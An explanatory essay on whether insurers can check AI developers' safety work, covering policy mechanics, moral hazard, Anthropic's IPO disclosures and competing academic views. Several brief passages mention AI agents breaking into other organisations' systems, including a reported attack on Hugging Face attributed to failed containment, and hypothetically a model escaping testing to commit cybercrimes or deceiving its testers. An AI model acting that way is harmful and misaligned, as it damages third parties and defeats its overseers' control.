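# Insurers as an outside check on AI developers, and their reliance on what developers disclose

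## How an AI developer is insured, and what makes an insurer an outsider

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to others for harm it has caused them. Most large companies buy it, including developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Some scholars and insurers have proposed that insurers could also check AI developers' safety work from outside, since they lose money when a developer they insure has an accident.

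The case for an outside check starts with the fact that one company usually designs a model's safeguards, tests them, decides whether the results are good enough and writes the public report. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 before its first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It also said it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a company overlooks a capability, it won't build a filter for it, test for it or include it in the published report.

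Time pressure spreads in the same way. Anthropic acknowledged that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also warned that added safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

Safeguards protect less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses a tenth of dangerous requests. If they fail for unrelated reasons, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests, one in ten gets past, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. An outsider helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the developer's, and an inspector who reads only the developer's report will miss whatever the developer missed.

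### From application to claim

Four parties usually take part in a large policy. The developer is the policyholder. A broker, such as Marsh or Aon, acts for the developer and takes its application to insurers. The insurer underwrites the policy, which means deciding whether to cover the risk, on what conditions and at what price. The insurer often buys reinsurance, which passes part of its risk to another company, such as Munich Re.

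Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to accounting firms. The broker's application describes the agent, the developer's past claims, the tests the developer has run and who can switch the agent off. The underwriter asks more questions, perhaps runs some tests, and makes an offer. The premium, the price of the policy, is \$6 million a year. The policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, is \$50 million. The developer pays the first \$5 million of any loss, which is called the retention. The offer comes with a condition (a human must approve any deletion of client records) and an exclusion (the insurer won't pay regulatory fines).

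Some months later the agent corrupts the accounts of several hundred clients, and they sue. The developer notifies the insurer, which checks whether the event fits the policy's definitions, whether an exclusion applies, whether the developer complied with the condition and whether the application was truthful. If all is in order and the claims settle for \$80 million, the developer pays the first \$5 million (the retention), the insurer pays the next \$50 million (the limit), and the developer pays the remaining \$25 million. In general, for a loss X, a retention R and a limit L that applies above the retention, the insurer pays nothing if X is below R, and otherwise the smaller of X − R and L. A developer that wants a higher limit has its broker arrange layers of cover from several insurers, with each layer paying once the one below it is used up.

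Insurance can also make accidents more likely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defines moral hazard as the drop in a policyholder's incentive to take care once the risk has moved to an insurer, and argues that the size of the policy limit largely determines how big the drop is. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.)

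Suppose the invented developer's \$80 million loss has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, and a better approval system costing \$3 million a year would halve that chance. The system would prevent an average of \$4 million in losses a year, so a developer without insurance would buy it. With insurance, the developer bears only \$30 million of the loss. The system would save it an average of \$1.5 million a year, less than the system costs, so it would not buy it.

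The other \$2.5 million of the saving goes to the insurer, so it has a reason to act. It can offer a discount of up to \$2.5 million for installing the approval system, make the system a condition of cover, or refuse to renew without it. Trout's list of insurers' tools also includes monitoring, coaching, refusing claims when the policyholder has broken the terms, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard created by the cover. Most of these tools work only if the insurer can tell whether the approval system exists and works.

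An insurer's ignorance also hurts it before the sale, through what insurers call adverse selection. Suppose two developers submit identical applications, but one is likely to cost \$1 million a year in claims and the other \$9 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge both about \$5 million. The careful developer finds that too expensive and buys little or nothing, so the insurer collects \$5 million from the developer likely to cost it \$9 million.

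Both problems get worse when an insurer has less information. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the information gap as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Its argument is about businesses that use AI, whose insurers often don't know which models the businesses run or whether the controls they claim to have exist. An insurer of Anthropic knows whose model it is covering, but it still has to find out what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

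### The policies a developer holds

Brokers told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AI companies have the usual corporate insurance policies (the report also ran in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Insurers wrote most of these policies for older kinds of accident, and each covers a different kind of loss.

General liability insurance pays for bodily injury and property damage to people outside the company. If a family blames a chatbot for a suicide, the developer's lawyers would look at this policy first because the claim is for a death. The insurer might reply that the harm came from a professional or technology service, which many of these policies exclude.

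Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers customers' financial losses when a product or service fails. If a coding agent wipes a customer's database and the customer sues for lost business, the developer would claim on this policy. The accounting agent above is a similar case.

Cyber insurance mainly covers the policyholder's own costs after an intrusion, such as investigators, restored systems and lost income, along with claims from people whose data leaked. It is designed for a policyholder who is the victim. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, which puts the developer on the attacker's side. The victim's cyber insurer would pay the victim first and might then try to recover the money from the developer. The developer would have to look for cover elsewhere in its own policies.

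Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) shields executives from personal liability for how they ran the company, and it commonly covers the company too when shareholders sue over misleading statements. It matters more once a developer sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing disclosed rising D&O costs. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that D&O insurance could help enforce the voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. If staff report a safety problem internally under the agreement, he argued, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny executives coverage. That threat might make executives fix problems sooner, but it might also make them less willing to have problems written down.

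One accident can go uncovered by all four policies, because insurers use exclusions to shift losses to whichever policy they think should cover them. A D&O policy may exclude bodily injury, and a general liability policy may exclude cyber incidents. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a Bloomberg Law article by policyholder lawyers, argues that these ordinary exclusions are, for now, a bigger worry than the AI exclusions that many insurers have begun to file. Policyholder lawyers make their living from coverage disputes, but the point follows from the wording of the policies. Aon estimates in the Wall Street Journal report that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry is silent cover, meaning that the policies neither name AI nor exclude it.

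A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses. Munich Re offers one for errors by AI models with a limit of up to \$50 million, and CSIS puts the highest limits in this specialist market at \$25 million to \$50 million per policyholder. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to a Bloomberg Law article, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. A black-box exclusion would leave a developer like Anthropic with very little cover, since Anthropic concedes that nobody can fully control what its models produce.

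### What OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have

The only public figure for OpenAI's insurance comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that the company had secured about \$300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* attributes the number to people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that others disputed it, and describes Aon as the insurer, though Aon is a broker. According to an excerpt of the Financial Times article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, the people who disagreed about the amount agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses. The figure is anonymously sourced, disputed and more than a year old, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

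OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, in which a company sets aside its own money for claims, sometimes through an insurer it owns (a captive). It had roughly \$60 billion of investor funds to draw on at the time, about 200 times the reported cover.

A registration statement might settle the question for OpenAI, but the company submitted its own confidentially in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, CNN, 2026). OpenAI may list in 2027 at the earliest, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). For now, Anthropic's registration statement is the only public filing in which a developer of this kind describes its insurance to investors.

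In the summary of risks in its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", a line quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes a similar admission about the company's current policies. The National Law Review has the fullest extracts. Anthropic names three sources of liability that might exceed its cover: misuse by third parties, the models' own behaviour, and use in high-risk settings. It calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all. It doubts that any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, has the capacity or expertise to insure against a catastrophe.

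These statements show only that Anthropic and its lawyers consider a gap in coverage possible. Companies about to sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. The regulator does not vouch for the contents, according to the cover page of Anthropic's filing. The statements also give no limits, retentions or conditions, and a reader would need the conditions to learn whether any insurer has asked Anthropic to change how it works.

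Anthropic's \$1.5 billion copyright settlement is firmer evidence of a gap, because Anthropic actually owed the money. Sellers reports that insurance did not fully pay for it, The Decoder reports that Anthropic used internal resources to help fund it, and CSIS reports that the money came from Anthropic's balance sheet. These accounts don't establish whether insurers paid any share. Because the dispute was about copyright, it is weak evidence of how the policies would cover an accident. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear another party's losses without limit. Every insurance policy has a limit, so Anthropic would have to pay any losses above it.

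Anthropic can afford to pay large claims itself. It held \$131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A \$50 million policy comes to about 0.04 percent of that. Anthropic then raised more than \$107 billion in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Some of the cash is needed elsewhere, since the company has committed to about \$895 billion of purchases and leases, with \$69.8 billion due within a year. Even so, it could survive a \$50 million claim without insurance.

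An AI developer may also want insurance to reassure regulators and investors. Insurers sell specialist cover to the major AI companies partly for this purpose, according to the Wall Street Journal, because a policy shows that an outside party has assessed the risk and will stake its own money on that assessment. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that nobody sells it on that scale. Testudo sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in describing strong demand.

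### Three tests of an outside check

Whether an insurer can act as a check on a developer depends on three things besides separate ownership, which a public relations firm also has.

To count as an outsider, an insurer needs **its own money at stake**. The policy limit overstates that stake, because reinsurers cover part of the loss. If the accounting agent's insurer passes 60 percent of every claim to a reinsurer, it keeps only \$1 million of the \$2.5 million a year that the better approval system would save. A yearly inspection costing \$1.5 million would be worthwhile for an insurer that kept the whole risk, but this one would lose money on it unless the reinsurer shared the bill. The insurer's loss also stops growing once it reaches the policy limit. With a \$50 million limit above a \$5 million retention, the insurer loses the same amount from a \$60 million accident as from a \$60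 billion one, so it has no greater financial reason to prevent the second. A captive fails this test outright, because its money belongs to the developer.

An insurer acting as an outside check needs **the power to impose terms or refuse coverage**, and refusal has to have consequences for the developer. CSIS points to fire safety, where building owners follow the codes mainly because they can't get fire insurance otherwise. Any insurer can write a condition into an offer, but a developer with more than \$100 billion in the bank can turn the offer down unless a customer, an investor or a law requires it to have the policy.

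An insurer also needs **information of its own**, facts that the developer did not select for it. Beazley, a specialist insurer, now asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS, but the applicant supplies the answers. Embedded evaluators, the outside specialists whom Anthropic has agreed to host, might learn far more, but they don't pay for accidents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, notes that hosting them is the one part of Anthropic's plan for pacing AI development that the company will carry out alone. Munich Re came closer to combining independent evaluation with responsibility for losses when it evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself and then insured the tool's performance. A mortgage tool has one job, and an engineer can compare its decisions with what later happened to the loans. To test Claude in the same way, an underwriter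 would first have to choose which of its uses to test, and would need access to the model and its safeguards that only Anthropic can give.

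## The case that insurers can hold developers to account

The idea that insurers can do a regulator's job is older than today's AI companies. The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing regulation* (2012) that private insurers already do some of the work of safety agencies and courts, and sometimes do it better.

Ben-Shahar and Logue start by comparing what agencies, courts and insurers know about risks and what they lose by misjudging them. An agency that sets a bad safety standard doesn't pay for the resulting accidents, and it can usually inspect only a small sample of what it regulates. A court learns only what the two sides choose to tell it. An insurer that misjudges the risk of fire at a factory has to pay for the damage. In a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, they add that an agency can carry on with inaccurate information, while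 an insurer with inaccurate premiums loses profit and may eventually go out of business.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have a reason to prevent claims, because once a policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out. This is their reply to economists, who usually expect insurance to make people careless. Insurers also have a reason to look for precautions before the sale. Suppose a precaution costs a company \$10,000 a year and cuts its expected claims by \$50,000. An insurer can require the precaution and lower the premium by \$30,000. The company and the insurer are each \$20,000 better off, and rival insurers that missed the precaution lose customers.

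Pricing also lets an insurer avoid an all-or-nothing choice. A regulator has to decide whether every building must have sprinklers, but an insurer can charge more for buildings without them and leave the decision to the owners, who know what sprinklers would cost them. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that some environmental insurers have offered discounts of up to 30 percent to firms that join stricter private management schemes with on-site audits. Insurers can also make the law more specific. Courts often require "reasonable care", which gives a company little guidance in advance, but an insurance policy can require human approval for any deletion of client records.

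Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's ("The profit motive is not a panacea"). Most of their examples involve cars, homes and workplaces, where insurers see many similar accidents. Lior's *Insuring AI* (2022) applies the argument to a technology with few accidents on record. She wants the companies that make AI systems, rather than their users, to buy liability cover. She thinks strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault, would give these companies the strongest reason to buy it.

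One of Lior's examples is a robot security guard that ran over a toddler in a Californian shopping centre in 2016. An underwriter can learn little from one such accident, but after enough of them insurers would know when these robots fail, and could set prices and give advice accordingly. Lior concedes that insurers may not yet know more about AI than governments do, and that empirical studies often find insurers lacking the incentive or the ability to regulate well, but she expects them to learn faster than anyone else. That is more plausible for shopping-centre robots than for the largest AI models, because the first big claim involving those models could come from a disaster.

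There may at least be an AI insurance market to learn from. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about whether AI liability is insurable will turn out to be exaggerated. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a \$16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham is also a prominent sceptic of insurers as regulators, which is consistent with this prediction because insurers can sell a lot of cover without making anybody safer. Lior (2025), in *E/Insuring the AI Age*, interviewed underwriters, brokers and AI users, who linked the growth of AI-specific insurance to the prospect of new regulation and heavy fines, so on their account insurance would follow the law more than replace it.

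### Who pays when the inspector is wrong

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the most direct case for insurers as a check on AI developers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares insurers with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to certify that developers meet safety standards.

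Weil points out that under the leading proposals, a developer would usually choose and pay its IVO. An IVO that wants to keep the developer's business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one, so competition between IVOs lowers standards. Weil compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities shopped among credit-rating agencies for a good rating.

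Supporters of IVOs answer that the government could revoke the licence of any that are too lenient. Weil replies that officials would then have to second-guess difficult technical judgements, and private verifiers were meant to be used because governments lack the expertise to do so. He thinks the problem gets worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, because the developer would then have a reason to do whatever earns the certificate and little reason to do anything else.

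Unlike an IVO, an insurer pays for the harm if it clears a dangerous developer. It loses money on claims if it charges too little, and loses the customer if it charges too much. Its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to make further cover depend on fixing problems. It wouldn't need to know more about AI than an IVO does, because it could hire the same specialists or even the same outside firm. That firm would then be working for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

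Weil slightly overstates the contrast, because developers also choose and pay their insurers. An insurer that wants business can be lenient too, by undercharging or asking few questions. It collects the premium this year but may not face claims until several years later, when the underwriter who approved the policy has moved on. Trout cites research on this problem, which specialists call underwriter hazard. Even so, a lenient insurer is more likely to eventually lose money from its mistakes than a lenient IVO, which might lose only some of its reputation. Weil says that good verification requires having money at stake, but that this isn't enough. He also wants the law to make cover compulsory, policyholders to bear part of each loss, and insurers to hold enough capital to pay claims.

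### Light bulbs, cars and strangers

Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private American certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks its history supports his case for insurers. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. According to Weil, UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to the insurers.

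Manufacturers pay for UL's tests today and people still trust its mark, even though Weil objects to AI developers paying for tests of their own models. He argues that the person who buys an electric heater is usually the person it might burn, so buyers want a safe one and manufacturers have a reason to pay for serious tests. But if an AI model attacks the computers of a company that never used it, neither the developer nor its customer is directly harmed, so customers have much less reason to insist on safeguards that protect strangers.

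This explanation also means that Weil's case for insurers is weaker when an AI accident hurts the developer's customers than when it hurts strangers. In the earlier example of corrupted client accounts, a certifier paid by the developer might, by his reasoning, work reasonably well, since accounting firms will want an agent that doesn't ruin their clients' books.

Car insurers routinely pay for harm to people who aren't their customers. According to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, American motor insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action on car safety. Insurers fund the institute, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Weil highlights its ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. A buyer might not pay extra to protect pedestrians, but the buyer's liability insurer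 pays when the car hits one, and nearly every US state requires drivers to have that insurance.

The institute rates cars, while the insurers who fund it sell liability cover to drivers, so a car maker can't escape a bad rating by switching insurers. An insurer of AI developers, by contrast, would be inspecting its own customers, who could leave. The institute also depends on rival insurers sharing the cost of research, and Trout says such cooperation is the exception.

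It is hard to say how much safer the institute has made driving. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits insurers with contributing to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. But the institute opened more than halfway through that century, and the federal government began regulating car safety soon afterward.

### When cover reduces harm despite moral hazard

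Trout judges insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. To work out when they will, he begins his 2025 paper with an imaginary developer that is perfectly rational and well informed and pays for all the harm it causes. This developer would keep spending on safeguards until another dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm. An insurer could not improve on this, and its cover could only make the developer less careful.

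Real developers have other reasons to take too little care, which Trout calls distortions. An insurer may be able to correct some of them. When the distortions are larger, the insurer has more to correct, but it may not try or succeed.

Trout finds several of these distortions among AI developers. One is the race for customers, which pressures companies to release models before they finish testing them. An insurer has no stake in which of its policyholders wins. Another is that young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have to take rare disasters more seriously. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence.

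Another problem is that competitors benefit from safety research without paying for it. Suppose a new way of detecting dangerous behaviour in AI agents costs \$3 million to develop and would save each of five developers \$1 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered those losses for all five would save \$5 million, so it would have a reason to fund the research, but an insurer that covered only one developer would not.

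Ben-Shahar and Logue describe the same effect with Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too, but the buyer gains nothing from that. According to the Cato Institute article, insurers often gave discounts of 20 percent to owners who installed it.

Reputation is another shared problem. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole nuclear industry, and Trout thinks an AI accident could do the same to AI companies. Each company would gain from its rivals being careful but would prefer that the others pay for safety measures.

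Weil and Trout disagree about how much of the problem comes from developers being judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. Weil stresses that the worst harms could cost far more than an AI company is worth. In his 2025 paper, Trout found little sign of the ordinary version of this problem among the major developers, though he warned in a 2026 article that a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them. The two positions are compatible. A company with more than \$100 billion in cash can pay for most accidents, so the threat of a lawsuit should already give it a reason to prevent them. For those accidents, the case for insurance depends on the race, the shared research and the overconfidence, which are harder to measure than a company's ability to pay.

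Trout also expects insurers to be more useful for some accidents than for others. His examples from AI fall into four groups:

| | Customers are harmed | Strangers are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a model's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
| **Rare, above \$100 million** | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes |

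Trout thinks insurers could help most with rare accidents that harm strangers. Customers can't punish the developer for these accidents by shopping elsewhere, and people are especially bad at planning for rare events. But insurers are also especially reluctant to cover such accidents. Trout does not expect the market to solve this without help, and proposes a law requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own together.

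Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would benefit if policymakers agreed with him. His article with Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who founded AIUC, also describes how the company hopes to make money. Small AI companies need insurance to win contracts with large businesses, and they have to install the safeguards insurers require in order to get insured. AIUC develops the standards, audits and risk models.

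Trout and colleagues illustrate this with copyright. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months OpenAI and Adobe were making similar promises. Smaller companies bought insurance to make their own promises credible. The example shows why a small company might have to satisfy an insurer, but it gives less reason to expect the same of large ones, since Microsoft could make the promise on its own.

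### What a safeguard is worth in premiums

An insurer rewards care mainly by charging a lower premium. For example, a policy might have a \$50 million limit and, for simplicity, no retention. If each year has a 2 percent chance of an accident that uses up the whole limit, and no other accident can happen, the insurer's expected loss is 2 percent of \$50 million, or \$1 million a year. The insurer adds a loading to cover its expenses, capital and profit. With a loading of 50 percent, the premium is \$1.5 million.

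Suppose a better safeguard halves the chance of the accident. The expected loss falls to \$500,000 and the premium to \$750,000, saving the developer \$750,000 a year. In general, the premium is (1 + *m*) × *p* × *L*, where *m* is the loading, *p* is the yearly chance of a full loss and *L* is the limit.

The developer now has a reason to install any such safeguard that costs less than \$750,000 a year, even if it had never thought much about a 2 percent risk. But the developer gets the discount only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard works.

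The discount also does not reflect harm above the limit. If the accident would cause \$5 billion of harm, halving its chance from 2 percent to 1 percent prevents an average of \$50 million of harm a year. The developer still saves only \$750,000 on its premium, so it would not buy a safeguard costing \$1 million for the discount alone.

Weil argues that premiums can reward openness as well as safety. Suppose the underwriter knows only that the chance of the accident is between 1 and 3 percent. A cautious insurer might assume 3 percent and charge \$2.25 million. A developer that could prove its figure is 1 percent would pay \$750,000, saving \$1.5 million a year. Weil calls the surcharge a "tax on opacity and misalignment". A developer whose true figure is 3 percent would save nothing by disclosing it, so the insurer has some reason to treat secrecy as a bad sign.

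He suggests basing the premium on things an insurer can observe before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer has deployed its models. The insurer would reassess the premium after a big change, such as a major new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model.

For this to work, disclosure has to change the underwriter's estimate of the risk. If no available test can distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk, the developer pays the surcharge however open it is. A developer might also stay quiet because it thinks its secrets are worth more than \$1.5 million a year, or because it worries that a documented weakness will help somebody sue it. And an insurer that finds a risk too uncertain can exclude it from coverage, in which case there is no surcharge to reduce.

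Weil and Trout don't think the lack of past AI claims prevents insurers from pricing AI risk. Weil notes that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses. Trout adds that testers can attack a working AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. Such tests can show how easily somebody could misuse a model, but an underwriter also has to estimate how many people will try and how much damage they would do.

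If insurers can't judge individual safeguards, Trout suggests they could set premiums by cruder measures, such as the developer's size and how widely it deploys its models. A developer that expanded quickly would pay more, which might slow the race a little, but it would get no discount for being careful. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable even though it is hard to price. Those profits show that cyber insurers charge enough overall, which they could do without making their policyholders any safer.

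### Losses too large to price

Weil limits his claim to what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for. An insurer facing a catastrophe that would bankrupt it has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so its premium won't properly reflect that risk. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government keep monitoring the risks that premiums leave out.

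He still expects insurance to help indirectly with the worst cases, because many of the same precautions apply. Protecting a model from theft, containing it during tests and monitoring its agents would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. His example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blames the attack on weakened safeguards and failed containment, and argues that the worst accidents would involve the same failures.

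The overlap exists for security and containment, but not for every precaution. A developer might postpone a training run because it can't tell whether the new model would deceive its testers. The delay could prevent a catastrophe without preventing many claims below \$50 million, so the developer would earn little or no discount for it.

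## The case that insurers price and exclude without improving safety

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that people who want insurers to act as regulators expect too much of them. In their view, insurers that seem to be preventing accidents are mostly offsetting the carelessness that insurance itself creates.

The earlier example of the accounting agent illustrates what Abraham and Schwarcz call damage control. A developer without insurance would buy the better approval system, but an insured developer would buy it only if the insurer made it a condition of cover. If the insurer does so, it can point to a safeguard that it required, but accidents are just as likely as they would have been without insurance.

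They take a similar view of retentions, according to Trout. A developer that pays the first \$5 million of any loss has a reason to be careful, but only because that \$5 million is uninsured. Trout accepts part of this but replies that a small retention can change behaviour more than its size would suggest. The evidence he cites comes from health insurance, and patients who pay part of a doctor's bill are in a very different position from a company with more than \$100 billion in cash.

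Trout says nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm overall. He and the sceptics disagree about how often it does, which depends on what insurers gain from making their clients safer.

### What an insurer gains from safety

An insurer makes money when premiums exceed claims and expenses, whether or not accidents become rarer. On the \$50 million policy from the previous section, the insurer expects \$1 million in claims and adds its 50 percent loading, so it charges \$1.5 million. If the developer pays the premium and then immediately installs a safeguard that halves the risk, the insurer gains another \$500,000, which is the gain Ben-Shahar and Logue have in mind.

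At renewal, though, the developer will want a price that reflects the lower risk. With the same loading, the premium falls to \$750,000 and leaves the insurer \$250,000 after claims, half of what it expected to keep before the risk fell. Lower premiums can attract new customers to make up the difference, but there are only a handful of large AI developers.

*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) goes further and suggests that insurers might act to keep long-term risks high, because without those risks they would have nothing to sell. Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz dispute this. Their own argument doesn't depend on this claim, because an insurer can be indifferent to long-term risk without wanting more of it.

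Rival insurers make the problem worse. Suppose an insurer spends \$3 million testing the accounting agent and helping the developer fix it, and expected claims fall from \$4 million to \$2 million a year. The insurer needs 18 months to recover the \$3 million, but the policy lasts only 12. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer a price based on \$2 million in claims. The first insurer must match that price or lose the client, and either way it has spent \$3 million to save \$2 million. It can avoid this loss by making the developer pay for the work. It also has some protection if rivals can't tell that the agent has become safer.

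Competition also discourages insurers from asking hard questions, because a developer may prefer an insurer that only requires a completed form over one that asks for two weeks with its engineers. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes many start-ups competing to price and cover AI risks. Trout adds that insurers face a legal deterrent, because an insurer that takes on serious safety work for a client can become liable if the work goes wrong.

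### Two decades of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, predict that insurers will do little to make most AI systems safer. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which happen in public and may become frequent enough for insurers to model. Their main evidence is the history of cyber insurance, which Wolff studies.

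That history began with a 2002 California law that required companies to report thefts of personal data. People who learned that their data had been stolen could sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describe how the US government came to hope that insurers would also improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Ben-Shahar and Logue published their own case for insurers as regulators the following month.

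The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security. One reason is that insurers mostly assess applicants by questionnaire. A typical question is whether the company uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A company can honestly answer yes even if it forgot to turn on MFA for some old accounts, and an attacker may need only one of those accounts to get in.

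Applicants' answers to insurers' questions are a poor guide to security, so most cyber insurers set prices by revenue and industry. A company that improves its defences therefore pays about the same premium as before.

Checking applicants' answers properly can cost an insurer more than it saves. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses data on more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which information companies had about a 1.5 percent chance of a data breach and the median breach cost \$170,000, for an expected loss of \$2,550. A firewall that prevents 80 percent of that loss would save the insurer \$2,040, less than the \$2,960 that the firewall costs to run. That \$2,040 has to cover both the discount and the cost of checking that the firewall exists. The loss and savings estimates are somewhat too low, because a few very expensive breaches pull the average loss well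 above the median, but inspecting a small company would still rarely be worth the cost.

This obstacle is much smaller for an AI developer that pays \$6 million a year in premiums, since its insurer can afford an inspection. But Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers don't employ people who could examine a large AI model, and they expect brokers and clients to press insurers that hire outside specialists to keep the examination light.

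Insurers also have a reasonable defence of their crude prices. Minutes from the US association of state insurance regulators, NAIC (2024), record a presentation by the cyber insurance researcher Daniel Woods. He described research by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in which revenue and industry were the most important predictors of a claim. Among technical measures, the best predictor was how fast a company installed software fixes. A premium based on revenue may therefore be quite accurate but give a company no reason to improve its security.

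Trout's suggestion of charging developers by how widely they deploy their models is a partial reply. Economists distinguish the activity level (how many miles someone drives) from the care level (how attentively they drive), and crude prices can still limit activity, in this case deployment.

This would do little to slow a large developer. Suppose the developer paying \$6 million sells \$2 billion of agents a year, and its insurer charges in proportion to sales. The premium then works like a 0.3 percent sales tax. Nor would anyone pay more than \$50 million a year for a policy that pays out at most \$50 million, however many agents were in use.

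### Whether the required safeguards worked

In 2019 and 2020, cyber insurers received far more claims than they had predicted for ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. The insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. This supports the sceptics' view that insurers understood the risk poorly, but insurers can also require clients to adopt better safeguards, even without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk.

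Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is the usual example of insurers improving security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making it standard across industry. The security company Sophos also concluded from a survey in early 2024 that insurers' minimum requirements were in effect forcing many organisations to improve their defences. But Sophos sells such defences, and companies had other reasons to adopt MFA during a wave of ransomware, so it is hard to say how much of the change insurers caused.

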